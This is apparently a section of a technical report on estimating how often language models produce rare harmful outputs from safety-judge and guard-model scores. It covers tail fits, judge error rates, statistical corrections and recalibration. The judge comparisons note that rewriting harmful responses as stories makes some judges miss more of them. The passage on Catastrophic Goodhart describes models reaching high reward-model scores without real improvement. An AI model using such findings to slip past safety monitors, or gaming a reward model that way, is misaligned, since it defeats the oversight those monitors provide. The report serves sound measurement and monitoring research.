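A pilot experiment shows that sampling noise can look like a change in tail shape. Zhou gave Qwen 2,000 prompts at each of four levels of embedding noise and fitted the probability scores above the 95th percentile. The tail index rose from 0.69 with no embedding noise to 0.97 at the third level, and all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. When he repeated those two conditions with 30,000 prompts each, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009.

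The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. If the model is right, the standard error of an estimated index is about (1 + ξ)/√N for N exceedances. The difference of 0.28 then has a standard error of 0.26 (own calculation), so it was not strong evidence. The fit test could not detect this imprecision, because it checks only the shape of the curve.

Zhou uses the same approximation to calculate how many exceedances a comparison of two models needs:

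N ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference to detect, with 80% power at the 5% level. For a difference of 0.10 and an index near zero, this gives about 1,570 per model, or roughly 30,000 prompts at the 95th percentile. The scale affects this number as well. With an index of 0.91, as Qwen had on the probability scale, the requirement rises to about 5,700 exceedances, or 115,000 prompts (own calculation).

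The choice of threshold can create a false difference even in the larger sample. On the logit scale, Zhou compared all pairs of models at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, the indices of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap, but no pair passed this test at any other threshold. Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when he moved the threshold by two percentage points in either direction.

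His final comparison has a similar weakness. Zhou had planned to use the 95th percentile on the probability scale but moved to the 99th on the logit scale after seeing the poor fits. He discloses this and notes that no pair passes all his checks at any of the five thresholds. The 99th percentile was the only threshold at which all four models passed the fit test, but the test has the least power to detect a poor fit there because it has the fewest exceedances. There are about 300 per model, fewer than the 500 his protocol requires.

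This also weakens the negative result. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had mean logit scores and top-tenth means close enough for the comparison Zhou intended. Their indices differed by 0.095, just below his minimum of 0.10. With 300 exceedances per model, a difference would have to be about 0.22 to have an 80% chance of being detected (own calculation). Zhou therefore concludes only that he found no sufficiently large difference in the one suitable pair.

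The logit indices are also only approximately zero. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, the confidence intervals lie entirely below zero, which would mean that the logits have an upper limit. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds for larger models, other prompts or other classifiers. Zhou's comparison of tail shapes shows that the logit scale gives a better fit at the 99th percentile. He did not test forecasts on a larger set of completions, so his results don't establish whether the logit scale also gives better forecasts beyond that percentile.

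## When the classifier is wrong about the behavior

Even a perfect forecast of a classifier's scores must be converted into a frequency of the behavior, and the conversion depends on the classifier's errors. Besides judge models, these classifiers include guard models, which companies use to block harmful queries or responses in a running product. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the errors of both kinds. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

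### Judges and guard models checked against human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses. A majority of three human annotators had marked half of the responses as harmful. Another language model then rewrote the responses in different styles without changing their content. Human annotators gave the storytelling versions the same labels as the originals, but the judges' verdicts changed.

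| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Storytelling | Harmless responses flagged: original | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

These rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 harmless responses. WildGuard's 12% is six errors, which is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 24%. A judge with no false positives in this test could still have a true rate of up to 6% (own calculation).

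Responses with high scores are harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five attack methods on four open-weight models and collected human labels only for outputs that the StrongREJECT benchmark's judge had scored above 0.5. People rated 1,437 of these 6,642 outputs as harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average on a balanced selection of the same outputs. These figures don't measure how the judges perform on ordinary responses, because the selection left out plain refusals that the first judge had recognized as harmless. But a tail forecast uses the highest scores, so it depends on this harder group. Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge to estimate harmful responses.

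A classifier's stated probability can be wrong even when its verdict is right. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They measured expected calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. When the models classified responses, this error ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, more than their accuracy justified. The error also depended on which model wrote the responses. For the Mistral version of the HarmBench classifier, it was 3.0% on Qwen's responses and 30.1% on Solar's.

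Some guard models react to the query when they should judge the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama-Guard3 gave these blank responses an average 63% probability of being safe when the query was safe, but only 16% when it was unsafe. If such a model scores a deployment set, many of the highest risk scores may go to dangerous requests that the tested model refused.

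A developer can't always fix such problems by giving the judge a more precise definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the instructions defined safety differently from their built-in notion of it.

### False positives when the behavior is rare

Suppose a behavior occurs in one response in a million, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. Among a billion responses, 1,000 show the behavior, and the judge flags 900 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless responses. Only 0.9% of the flags are correct, and the share of responses flagged is about 101 times the behavior's true rate (own calculation).

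Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates every day how often users see content that breaks its rules. For an occurrence rate r, the expected share of flagged items is

flag rate = sensitivity × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r).

When r is small, false positives inflate the estimate by roughly the false-positive rate divided by r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. Missed cases can only reduce the first term. In the example, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 50% would change the flag rate by less than half a percent (own calculation). Pinterest therefore optimizes its labeling instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

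By the 3/m rule, showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless responses with no errors. Even if the judge had exactly that rate, more than half of its flags would be wrong, because it would produce 1,000 false positives for every 900 real cases (own calculation).

Ordinary validation sets are adequate for common behaviors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1% of the add-ons. The classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless add-ons in a validation set of 200, but correcting for its errors only raised the estimate to 26.5%.

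### The Rogan–Gladen correction

That correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it for medical screening in 1978. It solves the equation above for r:

r = (flag rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With the numbers from the example, the formula returns exactly one in a million. In practice, however, the forecaster has to estimate both error rates from responses with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the result. For a flag rate q among N judged responses, a sensitivity a, a false-positive rate b, and human labels for L₁ harmful and L₀ harmless responses, it is

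[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − r)²b(1 − b)/L₀ + r²a(1 − a)/L₁]/(a − b)².

The first term is easy to reduce by judging more responses. When the behavior is rare, the factor r² makes the last term tiny. The middle term, which comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, has no such factor and is the largest of the three.

The effect is easy to see in an idealized example where people label 10,000 harmless responses and the forecaster knows the flag rate and the sensitivity exactly. On average, the judge wrongly flags one of these responses (own calculation).

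| False positives found among 10,000 | Probability | Corrected occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 112 times too high |
| One | 37% | correct |
| Two or more | 26% | negative |

A rate can't be negative, so forecasters usually replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. A forecaster who does this would report that the behavior never occurs.

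The next table shows how quickly the problem grows as the behavior becomes rarer, with the same judge in every row. The last two columns give the number of human labels needed for a standard error of 10% of the true rate, either by correcting the judge or by labeling randomly chosen responses without one. The correction numbers include only the uncertainty about the false-positive rate (own calculation).

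| True rate | Share of flags that are real | Labels to correct the judge | Labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 1.2 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 120 million | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.9% | 12 billion | 100 million |

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. For a rare behavior, a judge with 90% sensitivity meets the condition only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.7 times the behavior's occurrence rate (own calculation). They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. None met the condition for that benchmark, although the best came close.

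The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in deployment as in the labeled set. If the false-positive rate were just 1% higher in deployment, at 101 per million instead of 100, the corrected estimate would more than double (own calculation). In the test by Eiras and colleagues, a change of style alone raised LLaMA Guard's false-positive rate by half.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored an AI agent's conversations with customers and recognized only about a fifth of the known types of failure. Where such a judge flags nothing, the correction has nothing to scale up, so the true rate could be zero or substantial.

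### Average calibration and the highest scores

A forecaster who directly uses the probabilities from a well-calibrated classifier can still run into these difficulties, because the usual measure of calibration averages over all predictions, and almost none of them are in the extreme tail. Suppose a classifier scores a million responses, is perfectly calibrated on 999,900 of them and gives the other 100 a 99% probability of harm, although all 100 are harmless. Those 100 predictions add at most 0.01 percentage points to the expected calibration error (own calculation), yet they may account for all of the ten highest scores in a tail fit.

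The measure used by Liu, Huang and colleagues can hide such errors even more thoroughly. It groups predictions by confidence in the verdict, so confident "harmful" verdicts fall into the same group as the many confident "safe" ones. If the "safe" verdicts are correct more often than their confidence implies, they can cancel out the errors among the "harmful" ones.

Calibration on one model's responses also doesn't carry over to a model that shows the behavior less often. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm for the first model. For the second, the odds that a response is harmful are a tenth as high, but harmful and harmless responses each have the same distribution of scores as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a score of 0.9 fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, which is a 47% chance (own calculation).

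Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared human ratings with scores from Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, before and after reducing a model's toxicity by several methods. For the original model, people were more likely to call a text toxic when its score was higher. After the strongest interventions, people often disagreed with the high scores that remained. Part of the reason may be that toxic texts had become rarer, which makes false positives a larger share of high scores. The interventions may also have removed the plainly toxic texts and left those that the classifier scored too high.

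### Classifier errors among the highest scores

The highest scores contain more than their share of errors because a text can reach the top either by being severe or by being overrated. In a simple model,

score = severity + error,

where severity and error are independent. The average severity of a high-scoring text then depends on which of the two has the heavier tail. In the following table, the normal variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential ones have a mean of 1 (own calculation).

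| Severity | Error | Average severity at a score of 10 | Average severity at a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Normal | 9 | 19 |
| Normal | Normal | 5 | 10 |
| Normal | Exponential | 1 | 1 |

When severity has a heavier tail than the classifier's error, the error shifts the highest scores by a constant and does little harm. When severity and error follow equal normal distributions, half of a high score is error on average, so a score that one text in a million exceeds corresponds to an average severity that one text in 2,600 exceeds. When the error has the heavier tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and a score of 20 indicates no more severity than a score of 10. This result follows from multiplying a normal density for severity by an exponential density for error. For a severity x and a score s, the product is proportional to exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(s − x)).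 As a function of x, this is a normal curve centered on 1, whatever the value of s.

A tail line fitted to incorrect scores could be perfectly straight and forecast new scores accurately, but it would describe the tail of the classifier's errors. Scoring the same texts again would not reveal this, because the classifier usually repeats its errors. Classifier error is therefore harder to remove than sampling noise, which averages out over new responses.

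*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same distinction in training. Developers often train a language model to maximize the output of a reward model, a learned and therefore imperfect measure of quality, while penalizing large departures from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward's error has a light tail, weakening the penalty lets the optimal model become arbitrarily good. If the error has a heavy tail, some models reach arbitrarily high rewards without being any better than the original. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error. This is only partly reassuring for a forecaster, because the exponential error in the last row is also light-tailed by the usual definition, and such an error still dominates the highest scores when severity has an even lighter tail.

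### From the score distribution to the occurrence rate

If g(s) is the link function and f(s) is the density of scores across responses, the occurrence rate is

r = ∫ g(s)f(s) ds.

A tail forecast describes f at high scores. The result depends just as much on g, and on scores well below the tail.

For a worked example, let the survival function of the score be e^(−s), and let c be the cutoff that one response in a million exceeds, so c = 13.8. Suppose every response above the cutoff shows the behavior, and below it the probability is e^(κ(s − c)), where κ determines how steeply the link rises. Then, for any κ other than 1,

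r = (e^(−c) − e^(−κc))/(κ − 1) + e^(−c).

The last term is the contribution from scores above the cutoff and equals one in a million whatever the value of κ (own calculation).

| κ | Occurrence rate per million responses | Share of occurrences above the cutoff | Share in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 10% |

A forecaster who knew the score distribution exactly and treated the cutoff as the start of the behavior would forecast one in a million in all three cases, which is too low by a factor of 2, 15 or 2,000. With κ = 0.5, half of the occurrences come from responses that score outside the top quarter. Each of these responses is unlikely to show the behavior, but there are so many of them that together they produce more occurrences than the responses with extreme scores.

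The column for occurrences above the cutoff also gives the classifier's sensitivity at that cutoff. A classifier with no false positives above the cutoff can therefore miss 99.95% of occurrences.

The realistic value of κ depends on the classifier. If the classifier is calibrated and its logits have an exponential tail that falls at rate λ, then κ is 1/λ as long as the probabilities are small. Zhou's toxicity scores suggest a λ of around 1, which puts κ close to the boundary where no single range of scores dominates. Guard models tend to be overconfident, which lowers κ. If the true log-odds are only half as large as the classifier's logits, κ falls from 1 to 0.5 (own calculation).

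With a perfectly calibrated classifier, the forecaster wouldn't need a tail fit for the occurrence rate. The link would be the classifier's stated probability, and r would be the average of that probability over a large sample of responses. But the classifier would have to be calibrated at very low probabilities too. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when both query and response were a single space. If it gave every harmless response a 1.2% probability of being unsafe, the average would be at least 12,000 times a true rate of one in a million (own calculation).

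### Human labels chosen by score

A forecaster can measure the link function directly by labeling responses from the full range of scores. The forecaster divides the responses into strata by score, has people label a random sample from each, and weights the results by the strata's true sizes. To cover the full range, Welbl and colleagues oversampled high-scoring texts for human rating and used weights to correct for the oversampling.

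For the judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, labeling a random sample of flags works far better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. About 89 of 10,000 randomly chosen flags are real. Multiplying that share by the flag rate gives the rate of detected occurrences with a standard error of about 11% (own calculation). The Rogan–Gladen correction would need about 12 billion labels for similar precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends the flag-based adjustment for attack success rates, and *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, also corrects errors only among flagged records.

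But the labels have to be very accurate. If reviewers mistakenly confirm 1% of the false flags, they will report about 188 real cases among the 10,000 instead of 89 (own calculation). Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers was measurably more accurate than a single review, so having several people check each apparent case is worth the extra work.

Labeling only the flagged responses also leaves out the occurrences that the judge misses. To look for them, the forecaster could label 3,000 responses from below the top 1% of scores. With κ = 0.5, these would include five or six occurrences on average, enough to show that the high scores are not the main problem. With κ = 2 or κ = 1, there would almost certainly be none. By the 3/m rule, finding none only shows that the rate in this stratum is below 0.1%, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate that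 the forecaster wants to confirm. Ruling out a one-in-a-million contribution from the lower scores would take about three million labels (own calculation). Stratified labels can therefore expose a forecast that is far too low, but confirming that a very low forecast is right takes far more of them.

Dobi and colleagues select items with a probability that increases with a risk score, rather than from fixed strata, and then weight each item by the inverse of that probability. In production, the labeled items contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as under sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and violations in 0.5% of items, making the selection probability proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional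 selection did. The interval widens because a few violations with low scores get huge weights, as in importance sampling. This problem is worst when many occurrences of the behavior have ordinary scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many machine verdicts. It takes the average verdict over all responses and adds a correction, which is the average of human label minus verdict in a randomly chosen labeled sample. If that sample represents the deployment, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the verdicts are.

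The precision of prediction-powered inference (PPI) depends on how often the person and the judge disagree. In the example, they disagree on about one response in 10,000, nearly always because the judge gives a false positive, while the behavior itself occurs in one in a million. The variance is therefore about 100 times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unhelpful. Here the best weight is about 0.009, and using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed by less than 1% (own calculation).

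Replacing the verdict with a score helps more when the link is steep. With κ = 2 and a known link function, the forecaster would need about two thirds fewer human labels. A standard error of 10% would still require about 17 million labels, and with κ = 0.5 the saving is again below 1% (own calculation).

Another limitation, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that the method becomes biased if the behavior is more common in the labeled sample than in deployment, as it would be after a deliberate search for failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in this case if the judge's error rates are the same in both. Random sampling within score strata also works, because the weights restore the true proportions.

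*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the need for labels by assuming limits on the judge's error rates. In its experiments, these limits lowered the variance but added a small bias, and the gains were largest where labels were scarce. For a behavior with a rate of one in a million, a useful limit on the false-positive rate would also have to be about one in a million, and the forecaster would need evidence from millions of harmless responses to justify it.

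### Recalibration at high scores

Recalibration adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match the human labels. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number. Liu, Huang and colleagues chose that number on a small dataset and applied it to the others. The average calibration error for responses fell for eight of the nine guard models but stayed above 14% for all eight. For MD-Judge, which had the lowest error before scaling, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. One number fitted to typical predictions can't correct an error that occurs only at the highest scores. Like the logit transform, temperature scaling also leaves an overrated text's rank unchanged.

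A more flexible method estimates the link separately for each range of scores. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which describes a production system for estimating prevalence in experiments, reports that high-score ranges often contain too few labels or violations for a stable estimate. In those cases, the system merges neighboring ranges until each has enough of both. Merging stabilizes the average but hides any change in the link within the merged range. If the probability of harm stops rising near the top because classifier errors predominate there, a single wide range will not show it.

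The forecaster can address this by labeling several hundred of the highest-scoring responses in the evaluation set. With 300 labels, the share of real cases has a standard error of at most three percentage points (own calculation), enough to detect many of the errors described above. The forecaster still has to assume that the link between score and behavior stays the same at the higher scores found in a larger deployment set.

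*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) applied a classifier's calibration to new data, assuming either that a given score still implies the same probability of harm or that harmful and harmless texts keep their score distributions. The choice between these assumptions changed the estimates far more than the limited number of labels did. As a check, the paper suggests repeating the estimate with an independent classifier and preferring the assumption under which the two estimates agree. But two classifiers trained on similar data may share the same errors, and would then agree on a wrong estimate.
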